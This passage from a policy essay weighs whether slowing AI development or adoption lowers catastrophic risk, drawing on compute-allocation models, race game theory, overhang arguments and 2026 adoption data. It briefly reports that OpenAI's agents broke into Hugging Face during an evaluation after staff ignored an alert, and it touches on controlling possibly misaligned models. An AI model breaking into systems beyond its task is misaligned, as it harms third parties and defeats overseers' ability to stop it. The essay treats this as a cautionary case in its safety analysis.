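The one exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. The first model is not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at the dangerous levels. Gan assumes that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

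Slowing down helps only if research is productive enough. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates this threshold for a company that already gives safety research about 15% of its computing power. If the company moves a little computing power from capability research to customers and keeps the safety share fixed, risk falls only if research productivity is above 16.3% of the fitted value. Below that, the extra exposure outweighs the extra learning.

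This threshold is much lower than 0.57. For values between the two thresholds, delay may well make AI safer, but it cannot keep the hazard under Gan's ceiling within his deadline.

A rigid ceiling on the hazard can even increase risk in this range. In Gan's simulation, the company slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the ceiling. If productivity is a quarter of the fitted value and full-speed risk is still 75%, the company falls 52 months behind and the risk rises by 20 percentage points, because the company spends years with a hazard just below the ceiling. Under the same assumptions, minimum shares of computing power, which take effect from the start, lower the risk by 15 percentage points.

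### Who gives up the computing power?

The main question in the second paper is whether computing power for additional safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means restricting AI use so that more computing power goes to technical mitigation, while development continues at its usual pace. Development slows if the computing power comes from capability research.

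Taking the same amount of computing power from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more, because safety researchers also get more time before each stronger model arrives. But customers lose in this case too, since they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company will no longer need for capability research once takeoff is over.

The better choice depends on how much of that computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it, taking computing power directly from customers removes more hazard per unit of service they lose than taking it from research (0.084 compared with 0.062). If they could use none of it, delay deprives them of less service, and taking computing power from research removes 0.111 per unit. The two sources are equally good if customers would end up with 63.5% of the total.

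These results also depend on how the company initially divides its computing power. Gan cites a frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If capability research takes that large a share, cutting it delays progress relatively little, and taking computing power from it sacrifices less than taking it from the other source, even if customers could use everything the cut frees.

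In the basic scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the company spends the freed computing power on safety research, mostly early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51% without delaying development. For the same loss of services, the best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

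Over five years, customers lose about 0.37% of their service value this way. Under the learn-then-replay policy with the smallest loss, they lose 4.1%, and a risk of 8% remains. On these inputs, a company can therefore reduce risk a fair amount with little loss to customers and without slowing development. Getting the risk much lower means a far larger loss, and the policies Gan found for doing so include months of delay.

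Either way, the computing power has to go to real safety research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very hard to verify, because most research will probably mix safety with capability. It suggests that companies publish nearly all the code and results from their required safety research. A company that secretly used this computing power to improve its models would then share the improvements with its competitors.

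### Should the extra time come early or late?

Delay is worth different amounts at different points in takeoff. For a short pause after which the company resumes its old path, Gan calculates

hazard avoided per month of pause = monthly gain in knowledge × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of takeoff, the value of a pause with the usual amount of safety research is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, or about 8% of the total hazard at full speed. The value falls as takeoff continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. After about 16 months, such a pause increases the risk.

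AI Futures Project argues the opposite, that time late in takeoff is worth much more, because going too fast is more dangerous by then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's formula, this means the monthly gain in knowledge grows as models improve, which he can test.

The table shows the risk that remains after different uses of a year's delay, starting from 75% in each case. Gan adjusts each policy so that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. "Tripling" means that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff.

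| Policy | Constant productivity | Tripling productivity | Half of knowledge becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety research | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Monthly ceiling | 65% | 10% | 77% |

The ceiling causes delay mainly late in takeoff, when the hazard becomes high enough to reach it. Of the four policies, it is the worst if research productivity stays constant and the best if productivity triples. AI Futures Project's preference for late delay is therefore reasonable if research becomes much more productive, but a regulator who relied on that increase and was wrong would waste most of the year.

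Early safety research lowers the risk more reliably than the ceiling does. Gan compares the policies under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger. Minimum shares lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

Delaying a single 12-month pause helps noticeably only if productivity triples and half of earlier knowledge also becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start is month 9, when the pause cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 if it starts immediately. By then the company has covered less than a fifth of the capability range, so even this pause comes much earlier than "late in takeoff" suggests.

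The table also shows that extra time without research lowers the risk only a little. A year in which the company stops improving its models and serves customers lowers it by 12 points under constant productivity, while a pause that gives the freed computing power to safety research lowers it by 55.

### Is safety research productive now?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spend it on alignment.

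The events of 2026 support the first part of this claim. No 2023 model could have given researchers material like the records of the Hugging Face attack. It remains unclear whether researchers can turn such material into protection quickly enough. Amodei gives no estimate of how much a year of research would reduce the danger. Gan treats the argument as a reason for optimism but not as a source of numbers that a regulator could use.

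Existing test results do not provide that number either. In OpenAI's coding simulation, flags fell 53% from Sol to Astra, slightly more than one halving, and the two models came out only a few months apart. At the fitted productivity and the usual 5% share, a halving takes about eight months, so at first sight OpenAI seems to have done better than Gan assumes.

But the number of flags per coding task does not measure the chance of catastrophe. It leaves out the danger that comes with greater capability, which Gan's hazard includes. A more capable model could misbehave half as often and still be more dangerous. The automated researchers' results do not settle the question either, because they cover only failures that people already know how to measure.

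### Does safety research need dangerous models?

Some people conclude from this that slowing down is self-defeating. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their argument before criticising it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The argument is that researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and may also need them as assistants. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align stronger models. If alignment research depends on frontier models, delaying the models also delays the research.

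This is a good objection to stopping long before models are useful for safety research. It is much weaker against slowing down once they are useful, because a company can keep its best model and spend longer working with it. In Gan's learn-then-replay policy, for instance, the company stops at a model that can already automate software engineering.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would waste AI models' usefulness for safety research. If competition doubles the speed of development, each model is the best available for only half as long, so people have half as much time to use it for that research before a stronger one replaces it. As a result, less safety work is complete by the time any given capability arrives.

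Gan's equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that at the slower pace, research would halve the hazard four times before a given model arrived, reducing it to 1/16 of its unprotected level. At double the speed, research would have time to halve it only twice, to 1/4. The step hazard of reaching that model would then be four times as high. State hazard would also be four times as high per month, but it would last half as long, so its total would double.

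If research produced fewer than two halvings even at the slower pace, racing would reduce the state hazard, because the shorter exposure would outweigh the lost protection. Racing would still increase the step hazard as long as research achieved anything at all. The example also assumes that the amount of safety research per month stays the same. A company could offset a faster pace by putting more people and computing power into safety, although with Gan's diminishing returns it would need a great deal more.

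Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the reverse, because fierce competition encourages companies to use their staff and AI systems to work on capability. OpenAI's record partly supports this. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence. The following year it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the company had not kept the promise.

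### Research that works only if someone can stop

*Against racing to AGI* also makes a different argument about restraint, based on a simple model by Carlsmith. In this model, safety research raises the level of capability that a company can handle safely, while capability research raises the level it has reached. The company uses risk evaluation to judge whether the second level is about to overtake the first. A warning that it is about to do so helps only if the company can then hold back.

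Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this applies to a large part of safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of progress. It also applies to methods for controlling a model that may be misaligned, which work only up to a certain level of capability. A company that would lose too much by stopping benefits much less from all of these.

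OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this argument. The alert of 27 June did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because staff did not stop the evaluation. When GPT-6.1 Astra had poor test results, OpenAI protected customers by shelving the release.

The argument doesn't cover all safety research. If better alignment training makes a model less likely to deceive people, it helps even a company that never slows down. But that company would be relying mainly on training methods, and would get less use from the tests that could reveal whether those methods had failed.

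Extra time can also reduce risk through laws, treaties and changes to institutions, not just through AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that these take a long time and that better models can speed them up only to a limited extent. A treaty between the United States and China, for example, might prevent a war over AI even if researchers made no progress on alignment during the negotiations. Gan's model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that only safety research can make a given AI model less dangerous.

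## How could slowing down increase risk?

A slowdown gives safety researchers and diplomats more time, but factories keep making chips in the meantime, and rivals who never agreed to wait keep training models. Most objections to slowing down concern side effects of this kind. Some apply when companies build stronger models more slowly, and others apply mainly when society uses existing models less.

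### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as computing power or unreleased capability, that builds up during a slowdown and could cause a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Its size depends on what the slowdown still allows. The essay *We're Not Ready* describes a hypothetical temporary ban on large training runs that lets companies keep buying hardware and improving their algorithms. If such a ban ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

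Suppose the ban lasts a year. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it quadruples during the ban. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which adds a factor of 2.8 over the year. The first training run after the ban would then have about 11 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. Without the ban, companies would have made the same increase in smaller steps, and researchers could have studied the model at each step. The ban would reduce people's exposure to those intermediate models somewhat, but it would hardly delay the final, stronger model.

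A real overhang would probably be smaller. Research on algorithms needs computing power for experiments, so Carlsmith expects it to slow during a serious pause. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train on them. No frontier developer has paused long enough to test these predictions.

Governments can also design a slowdown to limit the problem. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes as before. Governments could, for example, cap the computing power of training runs and tighten the cap as algorithms improve. By the estimate above, the cap would have to halve every eight months just to keep capability constant.

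Delayed adoption can also create an overhang. If employers put off using AI and then all adopt it together, workers have to adjust to several years of progress at once. The same is true if companies keep developing models but release them late. Gradual adoption largely avoids this.

### Less careful developers take the lead

When slowing down is voluntary, the developers who worry most about the danger are the most likely to do it. *We're Not Ready* warns that rules with enough loopholes could work like an "honor system", in which worried people drop out of AI development and less worried people race ahead.

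A careful company that slows down alone could raise the overall risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. The company has a 60% chance of being first to build a very powerful model, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. Its careless competitor would run a 15% risk if it builds the model first. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. If the careful company slows down alone and its chance of being first drops to 20%, the overall risk is at least 0.8 × 15% = 12%, even if the extra time makes its model completely safe. But if a law slows both companies equally and each cuts its risk by 40%, the overall risk falls to 5.4%.

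The events of September 2026 partly fit the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first commitments. Tristan Watkins of the IT company Advania UK notes in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that both already spent far more on safety than their competitors. He thinks other American developers might follow, but that this would take investment, not just lip service.

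The usual reply is regulation that binds every company in a country. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach, under which a developer would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next model was safe before going ahead, as aircraft makers do, but could still keep its methods secret from competitors. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks companies need no such rule. In posts quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he argues that they can slow down without anyone's permission and that they face huge legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Liability would restrain careless companies too, but only if they expect to lose in court and to have enough money for the loss to matter. It can't deter a developer who doesn't believe the accident will happen.

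This objection is mainly about slowing development. Holding back a release can have a similar effect if customers switch to a less careful supplier. The effect is weaker when adoption slows across a whole economy, because every supplier loses business.

### A race between two states

The problem is harder between countries because no government has authority over all of them. If one country restrains its developers and its rival does not, the rival may build the most powerful AI first.

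Carlsmith examines this with a simple example in which two countries could each build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, because slower work is safer. If humanity survives a rush, the country that finished first shapes the world order. If neither rushed, the order falls somewhere between the ones the two countries would have shaped.

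The example leaves open how much each country values these outcomes. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 100, a world the rival leads is worth 40, and a shared order is worth 70. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are:

| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | ½ × (0.5 × 100) + ½ × (0.4 × 40) = 33 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
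| You wait | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 |

If the rival rushes, your country should rush too, because rushing is worth 33 and waiting is worth 16. Finishing first would make extinction less likely and lead to a world your country prefers. If the rival waits, waiting is worth more, at 63 compared with 50 for rushing. Rushing would put your country in a better position afterwards, but it would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%.

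If the rival sees its own choices in the same way, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both countries rush or both wait, and neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will help.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game, both sides would prefer that neither rushed, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so an agreement to wait needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs confidence that the other will wait. With the values above, your country should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 57% likely to wait. A government that assumes its rival is acting in bad faith will rush, which gives the rival a good reason to rush too.

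But mutual waiting stops being stable if slower development makes AI only a little safer. With these values, the risk when neither country rushes has to be below about 29%, or your country would do better to rush against a rival who waits. Mutual waiting also stops being stable if a country cares enough about being in charge. If the shared order were worth 50 instead of 70, rushing against a rival who waits would be worth 50 and waiting only 45, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

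A single government that doubts the danger can start a race. If it puts the extinction risk at 1% whatever anyone does, rushing while its rival waits is worth 99 to it, and waiting too is worth about 69. It will rush whatever the other country does, and the other country's best reply is to rush as well. The doubting government would not want a treaty, because it values a mutual race and a mutual slowdown equally.

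Greater danger can instead favor waiting. Two hurried projects might fail independently, so a race between them would be more dangerous than either project alone. If that pushed the chance of extinction above 77%, your country would do better to wait even if its rival rushed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, then argue that its payoffs should change. In the initial version, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and being left behind 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks it brings. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it, and a country that lost control of its own AI would not dominate anyone. Racing alone then has no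 advantage over mutual restraint. Only the order of these numbers matters, and the change from 4 to 3 is a judgement that someone who rates AI's military potential more highly could reject.

The objection applies to slower development. It also applies to slower adoption by armed forces and intelligence services, since a country gains little military strength from a model it does not use.

### How long would the American lead last?

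A country that slows down alone keeps its lead only until its rival catches up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months and cites other estimates of roughly seven. It also suggests that the gap may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research. By August, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW (2026) described China as just a few months behind.

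CAISI compared publicly available models. Companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems in each country could be larger or smaller than CAISI found.

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined export controls on chips securing a two-year lead over China, with American companies perhaps spending six months of it on safety. If the lead is eight months, that would use up three-quarters of it. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic still bases its case for leadership by democracies on a large advantage in computing power.

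That advantage would shrink if the leader paused. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at the current rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Because the underlying estimate is uncertain, the first figure could be anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Automated research might shorten these times, and a pause that cut off computing power for experiments might lengthen them.

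Developers who are behind also learn from those who are ahead. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, a pause in new American releases would slow China too, though probably less than it would slow the United States.

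### What Washington and Beijing said

Amodei's September essay called for slower development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on selling China advanced chips. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed it. Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He added that "we can put guardrails", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett called Amodei's safety measures "actually pretty sensible", but he was referring to company safeguards such as independent access to models and did not endorse slower development.

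The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him calling for "open and inclusive" development. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to *The Korea Times*.

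Both reactions make mutual restraint look less likely. Trump treated AI as a contest in which only winning matters, and Chinese officials saw a safety proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. But neither government was responding to an offer of equal limits on both sides, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

Amodei thinks some agreements are much easier than others, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible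 if both sides obey the limit, but a country that obeyed it alone would lose ground each month, though more slowly than if it had paused.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Forcing developers to stop takes power, which the people holding it could abuse. Limits on chips need only fairly mild enforcement, because large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are harder to police, because researchers can improve them with much less visible equipment. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was doing so in secret would be frightening in itself. But a treaty without good verification encourages cheating. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned it.

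Within one country, a regulator can approve models without owning any, but rival states have no neutral body that could do the same. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors might need to see its developer's secrets, and American officials would expect some of those secrets to reach China. Governments could avoid this problem by merging their AI projects, or one dominant country could enforce the limits on everyone else. Both arrangements would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, which Carlsmith names as his most prominent worry about how restraint could do more harm than good.

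The problem also arises on a smaller scale among companies. Amodei wants the US government to help frontier companies coordinate and to exempt them from some competition law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects in The Times of Israel that a few powerful laboratories in one country would then set the limits for everybody. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but leading companies do have an interest in rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow.

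Developing AI at full speed could also concentrate power in whichever company or state gets furthest ahead. Slower progress would give courts, parliaments and other countries more time to prepare. Governments could split oversight among several bodies, publish what those bodies do, and set an end date for their powers. These precautions should work better for a domestic licensing system than for a world authority strong enough to override the United States or China.

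Rules that slow ordinary adoption create much less of this danger, since a health ministry that delays a diagnostic tool gains no control over frontier AI. Slower release creates more of it, because a company can grow more powerful by keeping its best models to itself.

### Institutions and defenders without experience

Criminals will not wait for an official trial before using AI. If banks, hospitals and government offices adopt AI more slowly than their attackers do, the attackers gain an advantage. This objection applies mainly to slower adoption and is strongest for organisations that protect others.

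Regulators have to judge a technology that they may hardly have used. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warned that the US federal government was adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and that a widening gap could leave it unable to respond to emergencies caused by AI. An agency in that position might also have to adopt AI hurriedly during the emergency, with no experienced staff. Lawmakers have a similar problem. Senator Chris Coons told Bloomberg in September 2026 that too few members of Congress kept up with the technology, according to The Business Times.

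Security companies disagree about how much slowing frontier AI development would help. Heath Mullins of ExtraHop told TechRadar that it would give defenders time to see what AI systems are doing on their networks. He also expects every organisation to depend on AI agents for defence, because people react too slowly to automated attacks. Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security pointed out that slowing the next generation of agents does nothing to secure the agents already working with real passwords. Both companies sell security products. Their points are compatible, because a bank could use a pause in development to learn how to monitor the agents it already has.

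So the objection becomes an argument for slower development if defenders keep adopting AI in the meantime. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview followed this principle. A blanket restriction can have the opposite effect, as when the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off defenders along with everyone else.

An office that relies on AI without checking it may lose the skills needed to notice a failure, so more use does not automatically produce useful experience. Supervised trials give staff practice with less risk.

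### Benefits delayed and lives lost

Slowing down also delays any benefits AI would bring. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short essay, compares AI with nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but power companies met growing demand for electricity by burning more of it. The essay argues that freezing AI would likewise leave existing harms such as disinformation in place, without the extra wealth that might pay for remedies. It concludes that both choices carry risks, not that faster is always safer.

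Slower adoption can lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital could adopt a diagnostic tool that would save 1,000 lives a year but cause 50 deaths through errors, and the tool's maker can halve those deaths within a year. Over ten years, adopting the tool now and never improving it saves a net 9,500 lives. Waiting a year for the better version saves 9 × 975, or 8,775. Adopting now and updating when the better version is ready saves 950 + 8,775, or 9,725. Waiting saves fewer lives here because the tool already does far more good than harm and the hospital can update it later. Waiting would be the right choice if the tool's errors outweighed its benefits.

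The potential loss from slower development is far larger and far more speculative. Carlsmith summarises a 2026 analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this loss from the standpoint of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve human lives, so anyone who dies before it arrives misses an enormous benefit. He argues that each year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of death from superintelligence enough to make up for the deaths from other causes that year.

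A simplified version of the calculation treats reaching safe superintelligence alive as the only thing that matters. If the risk from AI is *r* now and would be *r′* after another year, and a person has a chance *d* of dying in that year from something else, waiting is better when

(1 − *d*) × (1 − *r′*) > 1 − *r*

If a 20% risk halves with each year of delay, the first year removes 10 percentage points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, until another year removes too little risk to be worth the delay.

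| Yearly risk from other causes | What the figure represents | Years of delay worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Bostrom's figure for individuals, from an average of 40 years left to live | 3 |
| 0.75% | Carlsmith's figure for individuals, from 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people | 4 |
| 0.1% | Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe from causes other than AI | 7 |

For Bostrom, how quickly the risk falls matters more than how high it starts. Even if superintelligence were 99% likely to kill everyone, he would favour delay only while that risk was falling fast enough. He concludes that the best delay for existing people is fairly short, at most perhaps a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

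Carlsmith accepts the logic but objects to leaving out future generations. If humanity's long-term survival is what counts, the relevant risk of waiting is the one in the last row of the table, and a longer delay is worthwhile. He also doubts that Bostrom describes what people want. Someone who held the values the model assumes would organise their whole life around surviving until superintelligence, and hardly anyone does.

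The yearly risk could also change during the delay. Waiting becomes more dangerous if today's AI makes it easier to create a pandemic, but safer if it helps scientists develop vaccines. The argument also depends on superintelligence reducing these risks once it was safe, and Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after its arrival were dangerous for other reasons.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a broader case for speed. In its economic model, technology raises consumption but can either increase or reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less and will give up more of it for safety. If governments choose policies well, the yearly chance of catastrophe first rises and then falls,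 and faster progress brings the safer period sooner.

The first part of this argument applies to state hazard but not to step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that the result can fail if policy is bad or if speed itself adds to the danger, and people who fear a race to superintelligence expect both of these conditions to hold.

### Political backlash

An unpopular or mistaken slowdown could make later safety measures harder to pass. *We're Not Ready* describes how a pause might end because the public decides its supporters "cried wolf". The 2023 open letter calling for a pause is a possible example, since developers released stronger models for several years afterward without a catastrophe. Restrictions on adoption could cause resentment sooner, because people quickly notice losing a tool they use every day.

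The reaction to the September 2026 proposals gives this some support. The Straits Times reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference, and that Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of rules to protect established companies from newer ones. The Business Times reports that some Democrats are taking up AI risk as an election issue, and that former president Barack Obama has urged them to make oversight central to their campaigns. If attitudes to AI safety come to depend on party, each new government could undo the previous one's rules.

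But Trump's administration had favoured light regulation long before Amodei's essay, so most of the opposition may have existed before the proposals. Reactions also did not divide neatly by party. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called for companies and the government to find guardrails together. Doing nothing could also provoke a backlash, if a serious accident frightened politicians into passing hastily written restrictions.

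## What would slow adoption, and would that slow development?

Any attempt to slow AI adoption would have to counter strong growth. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that had used it in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, but by then an executive order had led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

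Large companies are more likely to use AI. Willison puts the share of businesses with at least 250 employees that use it at 40.7%, up from about 30% in February. The share of businesses using AI therefore understates the share of workers whose employer uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

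Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, based on spending data from the financial technology company Ramp. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the bank's small-business programme. Only 18% of the AI users among them had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Census sample is the better guide to how far AI has spread because it represents the whole country.

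ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion a year later, according to OpenAI's announcements as listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The last 200 million joined in about two months, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the news put people off, the effect was too small to show in these figures. OpenAI still gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion in December, so growth may have slowed since.

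### Who could slow adoption?

| Instrument | Who acts | What it slows first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or boycott | Individual users | Their own use, and one company's sales |
| Workplace and procurement rules | Employers and public bodies | Use by staff and suppliers |
| Licensing by sector | Medical, legal and financial regulators | Use in licensed work |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Uses in which mistakes are expensive |
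| Duties for high-risk uses | Legislatures | Use in areas such as hiring and education |
| Power to block a release | National governments | Public access to the newest model |
| Limits on data centres | Local and national authorities | Everything that needs computing power |

There is little direct evidence of how much any of these slows adoption, but the figures on users and spending give some idea of which are likely to matter.

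A boycott by individuals would have to be enormous to slow development. If a million people cancelled a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. It takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so the loss would be 0.6% of its revenue. About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users don't pay for it. If they left, adoption would fall sharply, but OpenAI would lose no subscription income.

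In *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, Davenport, who teaches information technology and management at Babson College, suggests that people spend less on AI and stop using it for frivolous purposes. He does not advocate a boycott and doubts that one would succeed. He also suggests switching to open-weight models, which would take revenue away from the leading companies but would not reduce AI use.

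Employers control far more spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about 250 organisations each spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic. Davenport cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 82% of businesses were cracking down on excessive AI use or sending work to the cheapest adequate model. They were trying to save money, and a company that switches to a cheaper model may cut its bill without using AI any less. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their staff could use it.

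Public bodies can also demand evidence of safety before they buy AI systems. This slows their own adoption, and if they buy enough, it may change what suppliers offer to everyone.

Licensing can keep AI out of particular tasks, but existing rules have not kept it out of regulated industries. In the Census survey for early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In Ramp's data, finance and insurance rank near the top for AI use and construction near the bottom. The nature of the work seems to matter more than how strictly the state regulates it. But a clinic can use AI for billing without anyone's approval, so these figures do not show whether licensing slows the use of AI in diagnosis.

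Liability can slow adoption by making AI more expensive to use. A hospital that must pay for an AI tool's mistakes has reason to delay buying it, or to keep a doctor checking its work. This effect is weaker when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular tool, as when people gradually lose skills.

Legal duties for high-risk uses are hard to assess because the European Union has postponed its own. Davenport thinks federal regulation is unlikely in the United States for several years, but that individual states are more likely to act. He also cites a Council on Foreign Relations survey in which 70% of experts thought a major AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

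The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was the clearest test of government power over releases, and AI use did not visibly fall during it. The Census figure for AI use rose from 20.6% in the two weeks to 14 June to 21.7% in the two weeks to 28 June, and the suspension covered most of the second period. Customers could use older Claude models or switch to a competitor, so blocking one model mainly delays uses that only that model makes possible.

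Limits on data centres are different because companies use the same chips to serve customers and do research. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers already want more computing power than it has, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). So a shortage of chips already limits adoption, and fewer data centres would limit it further.

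A company with less computing power would still choose which uses to cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers, about 7% on free users, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. If it had 20% less computing power, it could make the whole cut from customers' share and leave research untouched. If it cut every use equally, research would slow by about 11%, on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

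### From lost sales to slower research

People who want to slow development by using less AI are relying on a chain of effects. With fewer customers, AI companies would earn less revenue, and investors would be less willing to fund them. The companies would then buy fewer chips and develop new models more slowly.

While demand exceeds supply, Anthropic might lose some customers without losing revenue, because others who want more computing power could take their place. A company that did run short of customers could cut its prices. OpenAI told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Adoption can therefore recover even if revenue falls.

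Anthropic is a good case for testing the rest of the chain because it published detailed accounts before going public in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Partner fees and marketing take about 19% of that, which leaves roughly $55 billion a year for computing power and everything else.

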